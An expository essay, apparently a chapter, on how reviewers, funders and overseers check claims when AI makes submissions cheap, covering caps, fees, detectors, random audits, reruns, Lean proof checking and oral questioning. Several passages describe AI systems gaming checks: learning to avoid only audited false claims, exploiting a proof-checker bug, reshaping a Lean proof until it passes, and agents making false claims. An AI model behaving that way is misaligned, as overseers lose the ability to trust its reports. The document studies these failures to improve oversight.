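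The cap is also easy to evade, because arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it. A paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) could post twenty a month under ten names. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by having different members submit.

Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month is too little to tell, and the total doesn't show whether the papers got better.

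The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* designed its submission cap to be tighter for authors who submit weak papers. Under a one-year pilot that began in July 2026, authors can submit three manuscripts in a calendar year, but only two if editors desk-reject both. Each limit is one higher for 2026. Every manuscript counts against all its authors, so co-authors can't avoid the cap by taking turns submitting, and they have a reason to check work that carries their names. The journal argues that authors have been leaving quality control to reviewers and that a cap returns that responsibility to them (JPART, 2026).

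The extra burden on weak authors is small, though. If editors desk-reject a share p of an author's papers, then under the permanent rule that author can submit on average

3 − p²

manuscripts a year. That is 2.99 for an author whose papers they desk-reject 10% of the time and 2.19 for one at 90%. Authors who reach the limit can also try another journal, at least until it adopts a cap of its own, as in the American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026).

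Some preprint servers have closed for a while, which keeps out good papers as well as bad ones. SocArXiv, which hosts social science papers, turned away most papers about AI for about three months to relieve its moderators, as its director, Cohen (2026), explains.

### Limits on grant applications

Applications to twelve research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, now accepts only six applications a year from each principal investigator. One reason NIH (2025) gives is that AI had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 in a single round. Few investigators averaged more than six, so the limit should barely affect ordinary applicants.

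Other funders base their limits on past results, which makes the limits more like a penalty for rejection. For one of its schemes, Britain's Natural Environment Research Council limits how many applications an organization can submit if its success rate is below 20%, according to the council's *Discovery science*. The strictest limit is one application per round. A good applicant at a university with a low success rate may then lose the chance to apply because colleagues' applications failed.

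In April 2026 the European Research Council announced plans to make individuals wait an extra year to reapply after a low score, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Painful measures’ to limit resubmissions needed, says ERC head*. Researchers objected, and the council kept its existing rules for its main grants, according to Research Information's *ERC backtracks on resubmission rule changes after community response*. A longer wait is a larger D, which deters weak proposals more than strong ones but also delays good proposals that reviewers mark down by mistake.

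Even with all these limits, someone still has to read the remaining submissions. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, is also testing whether its own staff can reject some applications before they reach outside experts.

### Fees and artificial effort

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each email. The recipient's computer could check the solution quickly. Someone writing to a friend would barely notice the delay, but a spammer with millions of recipients would need far more computing power.

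In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton (2004) calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spam. They made one estimate from the economics of spam and another from spammers' ability to hijack other people's computers, and got similar answers. Data from a large internet provider then showed that puzzles this hard would also stop many legitimate senders. As a rough illustration, at ten seconds a message, a charity with one computer would need almost six days to email 50,000 supporters, while a spammer with 10,000 hijacked machines could still send 86 million messages a day.

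Requiring extra effort in writing has the same weakness. If a funder doubles the length of its form, the work doubles for applicants who write for themselves but hardly increases for those who use AI. But AI can't shorten a compulsory delay. Cutts describes a penpal app, Slowly, on which letters take longer to arrive the further away the recipient lives. Because she couldn't send a quick follow-up, she thought harder about each letter. A delay also holds up urgent and careful work, though.

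AI can't reduce a fee either. According to IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), the 2026 AI conference set a fee of $100 per submission to fund support for its reviewers, and waived it for papers whose authors had no other submission. A sole author pays nothing for one paper but $200 for two, because both papers lose the waiver. The waiver spares many newcomers, but not a student whose only paper is co-authored with a supervisor who has submitted others.

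The calculation with V assumed that every author would pay the same amount for acceptance. But a company laboratory will hardly notice a $100 fee, while a student without funding might struggle to pay it. The fee could then deter the student from submitting a strong paper without deterring the company from submitting a weak one.

### Penalties for careless work

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they evidently have not checked. According to CERN Courier (2026), the ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as a reference to a nonexistent paper or a leftover note from the AI telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich argued, as reported by 404 Media, that readers can't trust the rest of a paper whose authors left such things in.

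If g is what an author gains by not checking, p the chance of being caught and L the loss from the punishment, the rule deters carelessness when

p × L > g.

Authors who check their references run almost no risk of punishment, so this rule targets careless authors better than a cap or a flat fee does.

The weakness of arXiv's one-year ban is that p, the chance of punishment, may be very small. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale. In the biomedical audit by Topaz's team, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references remained uncorrected. If we take the other 1.6% as p, only a loss worth more than 188 hours of work will deter an author who saves three hours by not checking references. A year's ban is probably worse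 than that for a physicist who posts on arXiv every month, but it may not be for someone who wants one more line on a résumé and can post elsewhere.

Authors who paste in AI-generated reference lists unread will also become harder to catch as AI systems invent fewer references. Some citations will still not support the claims they're cited for, but this is rarely incontrovertible evidence that an author didn't check the references, because people misread papers too.

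A ban that deters nobody can still be useful, because it keeps the same person from trying again for a year. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said this was the main purpose of the ban in a post quoted by the blog Economist Writing Every Day. He also said that some of the papers arXiv rejects are far worse than the ones the public sees.

### Disclosure

FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned AI-generated text from its 2026 papers. For 2027 it will allow such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). arXiv also lets authors use AI as a research tool if they disclose it.

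Hardly any authors disclose that they used AI. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined 75,172 papers published since 2023 in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* and found that about 0.1% disclosed AI use. If authors actually used AI for 20% of papers, an editor who sees no disclosure should lower her estimate of the chance that AI helped with a paper from 20% to 19.9%.

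In Milgrom's example, readers could assume the worst of an author who withheld data, because they knew the author had some. Silence about AI is harder to interpret, since authors who did not use it also have nothing to disclose. A funder can avoid this problem by requiring everyone to make a statement about AI use. The University of California, San Francisco requires investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop their NIH applications (*NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*). Signing a false certificate is as easy as signing a true one, but it may make punishment simpler if the lie is discovered.

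Authors have a good reason not to disclose that they used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments and finds that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether they did so voluntarily or because they had to. Readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiment also thought much less of an email's sender when they knew that AI had written the message. But the recruiters in the Tilburg study did not mark down letters that they knew ChatGPT had helped with.

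Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose even more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. Disclosure is therefore safer for authors who are likely to be found out, but few are. The loss of trust falls on honest authors even when their work is sound, whereas an evaluator needs a penalty that falls on unsound work.

Disclosure also describes how a text was written, which may be little help in judging whether it is right. Avasthi begins a post against the arXiv cap by explaining that Claude organized a list of grievances into a draft, which Avasthi then argued over and revised. A reader who knows this still has to decide whether the objections are good.

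### AI detectors

If authors don't disclose using AI, an evaluator can try a detector, as NIH says it will. Detectors vary widely in accuracy. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven on 91 human-written essays from an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, though they made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors on medium-length and longer passages, while an open-source one did much worse. Such results can become outdated when developers release new models.

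Even a good detector can be wrong about many of the papers it flags. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 papers, the detector flags 900 correctly and 90 wrongly, so 91% of the flagged papers are AI-written. If AI wrote only 100, it flags 90 correctly and 99 wrongly, so an accused author is more likely to be innocent than guilty. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the share of flagged papers that are AI-written drops to 67% if AI wrote 1,000 papers and 15% if it wrote 100.

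A correct flag from an AI detector shows only that the wording came from AI. The detector will flag a sound paper that AI translated from Korean but miss a paper whose human author invented the data. At *Organization Science*, rejecting every paper with more than 70% AI writing in its abstract would have removed 10% of submissions since ChatGPT's release, along with about 3% of the papers that editors invited authors to revise. That trade-off is reasonable for an overworked editor, but it would last only until authors learned of the rule and rewrote their abstracts.

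### Reputation and vouching

An editor can also rely on other people's judgment of an author or a paper. Gault reports that since January 2026, new authors on arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. In computer science, arXiv accepts review articles and position papers only with proof that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI.

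An author's publication record is hard to fake because AI can't change what reviewers accepted five years ago. In Spence's terms, an author's past is an index, a trait the author can't alter. But a record is better evidence about the author than about the paper at hand, and authors can now use AI to build one.

This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, just as they lost out when employers on Freelancer.com turned to work history. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* let an author submit up to 25 papers to CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, but at most one can be by a team in which nobody has had a paper accepted at an approved venue. A team of beginners with two good ideas must drop one or find an established co-author. Some established researchers might lend their names without doing much work.

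An endorsement helps an editor judge a paper only if the endorser has something to lose, because someone who risks nothing may as well endorse everyone. The cap at the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* creates such a risk, because a senior researcher who signs a student's weak paper uses up one of his own submissions for the year.

### What can bear on an AI system

An AI system pays no fee and has no career that a ban could damage. If the system that wrote the report on the bank's fraud detector invented half the report's references, these sanctions could punish only the analyst who submitted it, the bank or the developer.

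A cap does bind the system itself, since the bank can limit it to ten pages and fifteen references. That would leave the overseer twelve minutes for each reference instead of three, if she read nothing else. But the limit doesn't make the system choose its best-supported findings, so someone has to train or instruct it to do that.

Penalties can work through training, which needs no shame. Suppose a developer's grader gives 1 point to a report that claims a complete review and 0.6 to one that admits gaps. The developer audits 5% of reports and deducts L points for a false claim. Admitting the gaps earns more on average only if

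0.05 × L > 0.4, which means L > 8.

If the deduction were smaller, training would favour the false claim despite the occasional punishment. But the system may learn to avoid only the false claims that audits catch even if the deduction is larger, much as the models trained by Wen and colleagues got better at passing the checks people usually made.

Reputation is less useful for judging an AI system than for judging a person, because an update can change the system's behaviour overnight. An overseer can partly compensate by testing each version many times on tasks like her own, which she could hardly do with a job applicant.

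The people who run an AI system can also make it disclose more than a human author would, because they can record its commands and the files it opened. Avasthi similarly proposes handling preprints faster if they come with their data, code and version history. Honest researchers already have these, so attaching them takes little effort, but inventing a convincing set for hundreds of empty papers would be much harder. The proposal therefore meets the condition of differential cost today, though AI may make such records easier to fake too. The overseer can also ask the bank to hold the analyst responsible for every claim in the report, as arXiv does with its authors, which would give him a reason to check the report before she does.

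## Checking the claim itself: sampled audits, reruns and machine-checked proof

A penalty may make the analyst more careful, but the overseer still has to find out whether his report is right. She needs checks that false work tends to fail, however much effort went into it. Opening a cited page is one such check, because better prose in the report doesn't change what is on the page. If 95% of sound claims and 10% of false ones pass a check, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. That ratio stays the same however easy false claims become to write, unless AI also helps them pass. Some claims take seconds to check and others take years, so an evaluator with three hours has to choose which ones to check.

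### What a random sample can show

Suppose six of the report's sixty references are bad, meaning that they are fabricated or don't support the claim, and the overseer opens ten at random. The chance that the first is sound is 54/60. If it is, 53 of the remaining 59 are sound, and so on. The chance that all ten are sound is

54/60 × 53/59 × … × 45/51 = 0.32,

so she finds at least one bad reference 68% of the time. For K bad references in a list of N, and n checks, the formula is

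chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Bad references among the sixty | Chance of finding one in ten checks | Chance of finding one in twenty checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 43% | 71% |
| 6 | 68% | 92% |
| 18 | 98% | over 99.9% |

If the report's citations fail as often as those Seo and colleagues tested, she should expect roughly the result in the last row. Ten checks are plenty to expose a failure rate that high.

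If all her checks come out clean, she can calculate how much of the list might still be bad. When a share p of a long list is bad, n random checks all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After ten clean checks, she can be 95% confident that at most about 30% of the references are bad, and after twenty, at most about 15%. In a list of only sixty, the exact limits are lower, at 14 bad references after ten clean checks and six after twenty.

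These figures assume that she recognizes every bad reference she opens. If she is hurrying and spots only 70% of them, ten checks give her a 54% chance of catching at least one of the six, down from 68%. She also has to pick the references at random after the report arrives, because an author who knew that she always opened the first ten would need to get only those right.

From a random sample, she can estimate how careless the author was, which helps her judge the pages she won't read. The sample is much weaker evidence of whether the conclusion is right. Six bad references in the background chapter may do no harm, but one under the main recommendation could ruin the report. If she checks ten of the sixty references at random, she has a one-in-six chance of checking that one, and she would have to check 57 to have a 95% chance. It is quicker to work out which claims matter and check those.

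### Choosing which claims to check

Suppose the report concludes that the fraud detector misses cases because the bank's payment provider changed its data format in March, which has left the merchant's country blank in many records since then. The report recommends filling in the field from another source.

The overseer can write that recommendation in one sentence, then ask of each claim whether the bank would act differently if it were false. Four claims pass this test: the detector began missing more fraud in March, the field went blank at the same time, the missed cases are the ones with blank fields, and filling in the field makes the detector catch them. Ten pages on how fraudsters adapt to detection systems would not pass, even if they contained half the references.

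If each of the four claims independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an article on AI agents in science, the researcher Vivek Natarajan warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. This happens when the conclusion depends on that claim, which she can check by working backwards from the conclusion.

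She can then compare the checks by how much loss each would prevent per minute:

value per minute = p × s × L ÷ t

Here p is the chance that the claim is false, s the chance that the check would reveal it, L the loss if the bank acted on it, and t the minutes the check takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that acting on a wrong diagnosis would lose the bank $100,000. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the field did not go blank in March, and a 15-minute search of the bank's records would certainly settle it, so that check is worth $333 a minute. She thinks there is a 30% chance that filling in the field won't help, and an hour's rerun of the detector would reveal this nine times out of ten, so the rerun is worth $450 a minute. A background reference might also have a 30% chance of being bad, but the bank would lose almost nothing by relying on it.

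The rerun also covers more than one claim. Filling in blank fields can't make the detector catch the missed cases unless those cases had blank fields. Her three hours might then go like this:

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the summary and list the claims that the recommendation needs | 25 |
| Rerun the detector on the missed cases with the field filled in | 60 |
| Count blank fields before and after March in the bank's own records | 15 |
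| Open the sources behind the claims on the list | 20 |
| Open ten other references at random | 30 |
| Look for explanations that the report leaves out, and decide | 30 |

If the rerun fails, she can send the report back after 85 minutes. If several of the ten random references are bad, she should distrust everything she hasn't checked herself. The last half hour is for finding omissions, which no check of individual claims can reveal. Every statement in the report could be true even if the author left out that the bank raised the detector's alarm threshold in the same week.

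This plan assumes that the analyst has supplied working code. If he hasn't, the rerun could take her days, so she would do better to ask for it before she starts reading.

### Reruns and software tests

A rerun repeats a computation with the author's own code and data to check whether it gives the same numbers. This will expose a table of results that an AI system made up, unless the system also made up data that produce the table. But a program that counts every case twice will do so again. The overseer learns more if she changes the data, for example by using a month that the report does not cover or records she has taken from the bank's database herself.

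In 2026, *Organization Science* called for research artifacts, the materials behind a paper, such as its data and code. An editor can use them to try to rerun a paper's analysis, but if each rerun took two hours, a deputy editor with 250 manuscripts a year would need 500 hours. A journal could save most of that time by rerunning only the analyses in papers it is about to accept.

Programmers automate much of their checking with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Anyone can rerun a test with almost no effort, and the result doesn't depend on how tidy the code looks. But a test covers only what its author thought of. Suppose the bank tests a repaired detector on fifty frauds that the old one missed. A detector that flagged every transaction as fraud would pass, so the bank also needs a test that counts false alarms.

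METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines how much tests leave out in practice by comparing their results with the judgment of people who maintain real software. Developers measure AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source projects. A problem counts as solved if the AI's change to the code passes the tests. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

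The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected AI changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the software or did not fix the problem. The tests were a better guide when a change failed. The maintainers also reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and would have accepted a change for only one of those problems.

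The AI systems in METR's study had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the change after a maintainer's comments, so METR does not conclude that AI systems can't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. But a test suite written to catch ordinary human mistakes will still miss errors it does not cover, and training a model to pass tests does not reward it for getting the rest right.

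Tests can also reject good work. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so it may fail a different solution that works just as well. When a program fails a test, an overseer should check what the test required before concluding that the program is wrong.

### Hard to find, quick to verify

Mathematics has some of the widest gaps between the effort of producing a claim and the effort of checking it. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. It proposes that if such a map is reversible near every point, it is reversible everywhere. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which came out of work with the AI system Claude Fable. The map sends (x, y, z) to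 the three numbers

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader has to check two things. The first is that the map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space near a point, equals −2 everywhere. Because it is never zero, the map is reversible near every point. The second is that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output alone doesn't determine which one was the input. For example, at (1, −3/2, 13/2), C is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

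In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" and explains why the map was so hard to find. The determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which had to cancel. The map has degree seven, and a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it.

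Other people verified the map on the day of the announcement. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) did so with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. None of them needed to know how long Fable had worked or whether its explanation was good.

### Proofs that a computer checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software almost always does this checking because there are so many steps. The proof's author writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel rejects a proof with a gap, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

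On 20 November 2026, Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had made with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At four and a half minutes a page, the overseer would need 18,750 hours to read that many.

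The Lean community certified the proof within a day. It used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out a week earlier on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile without errors?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not some other one?
4. Does the proof hold without exploiting a bug in Lean?

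Computers can do nearly all the work on the last three. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the release that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Independent checkers matter because Lean's kernel had a bug this year that meant it could accept a false proof. An AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find such a bug. To get past several checkers written by different programmers, a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each.

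People have to answer Buzzard's first question. For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained the statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. Once they were sure of that one short statement, nobody had to read the 17 million lines of proof that followed.

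A valid proof is useless if the formal statement doesn't match the intended claim. Suppose the bank wanted a proof that its detector flags every fraud in a certain set of transactions, but the formal definition of that set mistakenly left it empty. Lean would accept the proof, because any detector flags every fraud in a set that has none.

Mismatches also occur in real releases. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by its models, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Buzzard's post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). In one paper OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the conjecture itself. OpenAI had never said that the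 code covered the main results. A reader who saw "comes with Lean code" and looked no further would have been judging the paper by its presentation, as if by the length of its reference list.

The written argument and the formal one can also differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the Lean version does not correspond to the written one. When an AI system translates a proof into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, provided that it is stated correctly, but the steps in the paper remain unchecked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve in every case. This result concerns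 the worst case, and an expert can often still settle what one short theorem means.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that trusting Lean is basically an appeal to authority. He believes the results, but says he does not know they are true until he has studied them himself. Lean differs from a human authority in that anyone with a computer can repeat the check. Friedman's point does hold for understanding, because a reader could be certain from a Lean check that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still not know why. An overseer who only has to rely on a result doesn't need to know why it is true.

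### Claims without a cheap check

Most of what an overseer reads contains no formal statement that could be proved. If the report includes a forecast that the repair will cut fraud losses by 30% next year, she can check the arithmetic today but not the forecast. Even next year's figure will show little about the forecaster's skill, because a single correct forecast may be luck. She would need the outcomes of about forty yes-or-no forecasts to tell someone who is right 70% of the time from someone who guesses.

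Causal claims are hard to check for a different reason. If fraud rose in the same month that a competitor tightened its controls, the report may say that fraudsters moved to the bank. Rerunning the analysis will reproduce the rise but can't rule out other causes. The claim about the blank field was unusual because she could change the suspected cause and see what happened.

Scientists usually have to build an experiment to check a claim. *Conjecture Machines* describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two, and Google DeepMind's AI agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's drugs blocked the scarring. Co-Scientist's developer selected this example, so it can't show how often the agent is right, but in this case an expert's judgment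 was no substitute for the test. AI can propose candidates faster, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to grow the cells.

Scientists report that this is already slowing them down. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours. Participants came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the figures are their own estimates.

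Records of what scientists do with AI are harder to interpret. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. They may have checked many of the other answers outside the chat, or not checked them at all.

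When a claim is impractical to check in advance, the bank can sometimes test it by acting on it. It could fill in the missing field for a random half of its transactions for a month and compare how much fraud the detector misses in each half. The other half would go without the repair for that month, and the result wouldn't show how fraudsters will respond over a year. But the bank would have its own measurement of the repair's effect before relying on the report's forecast.

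## Questioning the author and checking with a second AI

The overseer can question the analyst as well as check his report. Suppose there are 100 questions she might reasonably ask about the fraud detector, and an AI system has prepared him for 60 of them. If she picks five at random, there is only a 7% chance that he is prepared for all five. An analyst who did the work could answer nearly all 100. Follow-up questions are even harder to prepare for, because they depend on his previous answers.

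Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, describe this gap in a course on AI products at New York University. Students handed in thoughtful, well-argued project analyses, but many could not explain a single decision from their own work when the teachers questioned them in class.

### Oral exams run by AI

Business schools are bringing back oral defences, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026). The main obstacle is time. At the workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), computing teachers' most consistent objection was that oral exams don't scale to large classes. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a course in which examining 40 students took 20 hours.

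Ipeirotis and Rizakos therefore had a voice AI examine 73 students in two successive terms. It asked each student about their own project and then discussed a case from the course. The exams averaged 22 minutes in the first term and 30 in the second. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each graded the transcript, read the other two models' reasons and revised their scores. Grading cost less than a dollar per exam, and a $99 monthly subscription covered the voice AI. Beyond the subscription's allowance, a half-hour exam would cost about $3.40, compared with $25 for two human examiners at $25 an hour each.

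The three models initially gave identical scores on 29% of the graded items in the first term and 49% in the second. After reading each other's reasons, they agreed on 74% and 86%. The increase shows the models influenced one another, but they could have agreed on a wrong score. The instructor's grades were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model, though the instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after seeing the evidence for them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos have not yet compared the grades with those of independent experts working blind.

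Challen and Zilles found a more specific problem in a typed exam at the University of Illinois, where the median attempt cost $0.27. One AI agent talked to the student while a hidden one tracked and graded the answers. The first agent's follow-up questions sometimes gave away part of the answer, and the hidden agent credited students for it. The hidden agent gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, but a different model that read the finished transcripts gave it to only two. When the original model reread the transcripts, it also disagreed with its own live grades about two-thirds of the time.

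Human graders are not a very reliable standard either. Challen and Zilles each regraded the same ten transcripts and agreed on six. They also cite a study of a British medical exam in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail decisions.

### Fairness and hidden help

Oral exams replace polished prose with fluent speech, which is also a feature of presentation. *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* (Wright and Ji, 2026) warns that universities may reward students who already speak well instead of teaching the others to do so. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that marking fluency penalizes students who stammer. One international student at New York University knew the material but found it hard to put into English under pressure.

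Talking for longer did not help students there. The student with the shortest exam of the first term, at nine minutes, got the highest score, and students with longer exams in the second term tended to score slightly lower. But the models graded communication as one of five criteria, and nobody has checked whether the scores were fair to different groups of students.

In the first term, 83% of the students who answered a survey found the exam more stressful than a written one, and 33% considered the examiner fair. The AI often asked several questions at once and interrupted students who had stopped to think. It also spoke in a clone of a professor's voice, which students found aggressive. After the researchers changed the voice and reduced the other problems, 63% found the exam more stressful and 56% considered the examiner fair.

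Hidden help is harder to fix. If a second AI can hear the questions and feed the student answers, he no longer needs to prepare any, and the 7% chance could rise to nearly 100%. Ipeirotis and Rizakos, whose students took the exam at home, concede that neither the transcript nor the video would expose a student who repeated such answers naturally. Challen and Zilles held their final exam under supervision on locked-down computers. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports that even a supervised room may not be enough, because students can now wear glasses with an AI assistant built in.

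### Job interviews run by AI

The largest test of AI questioning comes from hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were in entry-level customer service in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test.

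AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Since the last two figures are almost equal, people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as those hired after a human one. Recruiters therefore hired more people without an obvious fall in quality, which suggests that the AI interviews gave them useful information, though staying for a month is a crude measure of quality. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, about 7% of the AI interviews had technical faults, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them.

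The experiment compared two kinds of interviewer, so it can't show how well either copes with applicants who have hidden help. Some employers have also given up follow-up questions, the main advantage of an interview, which makes their interviews closer to cover letters. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, describe the spread of these interviews, in which applicants submit answers online without talking to anyone.

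### Questioning an AI author

Questions are a much weaker test when the author is an AI system. A person who has invented a result must keep the story straight under pressure, but an AI system can reread its whole report before each answer and reply just as fluently whether the report is true or false. The overseer may also be questioning a new session that has read the report but has no record of the work, so it can only guess why the author ran a certain test.

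An examiner also usually knows the right answers. Challen and Zilles tested their system on AI-simulated students, one of which confidently made things up. That student got the lowest grade, but the grader could check its responses against reference answers. The overseer has no such answers, so she needs to ask for something she can check without trusting the AI.

She could ask for the exact passage that supports a claim, then search for it in the source. If the passage isn't there, the system has invented its evidence. If it is there, she can read a paragraph instead of the whole paper, though she should also read the surrounding text in case the system has quoted it out of context.

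She could also ask for predictions. Suppose she picks ten missed frauds that the report does not mention, asks the system which of them the detector will catch once the blank country field is filled in, and then runs the detector. If a correct explanation gives the right answer 90% of the time, the system has a 74% chance of getting at least nine right. If it were guessing, it would have a 1% chance. Getting at least nine right therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 70 in favor of a correct explanation over guessing.

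This works only if the system cannot run the detector before answering. A wrong explanation may also produce better predictions than guessing if it overlaps with the right one, so the overseer should choose cases for which the report's explanation and the main alternative give different predictions. If the alternative is that the bank raised its alarm threshold, she needs some missed frauds with blank fields that scored far below the old threshold, and some with complete fields that scored just above that threshold.

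A blunt challenge sometimes works too. Some of the coding agents described earlier withdrew false claims when users challenged them. But a withdrawal is evidence that a claim was false only if the system withdraws false claims more often than true ones. The overseer can test this by challenging a few claims she knows are true. She should also avoid the Illinois examiner's mistake of putting the answer in the question. "Which records did you compare?" is a better test than "Did you compare the records from before and after March?"

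### Asking another copy

An overseer who gets the same answer from two separate copies of an AI system doesn't necessarily have two independent witnesses. In the first term of the New York exam, for example, the researchers told the voice agent to choose one of eight cases at random for each student. Over the first six days, it chose the same case, about the property company Zillow, in six of seven exams. When they removed that case, it chose one on predictive policing in 14 of the next 22. The sessions were separate, but they used the same model and instructions, so they tended to produce the same choices.

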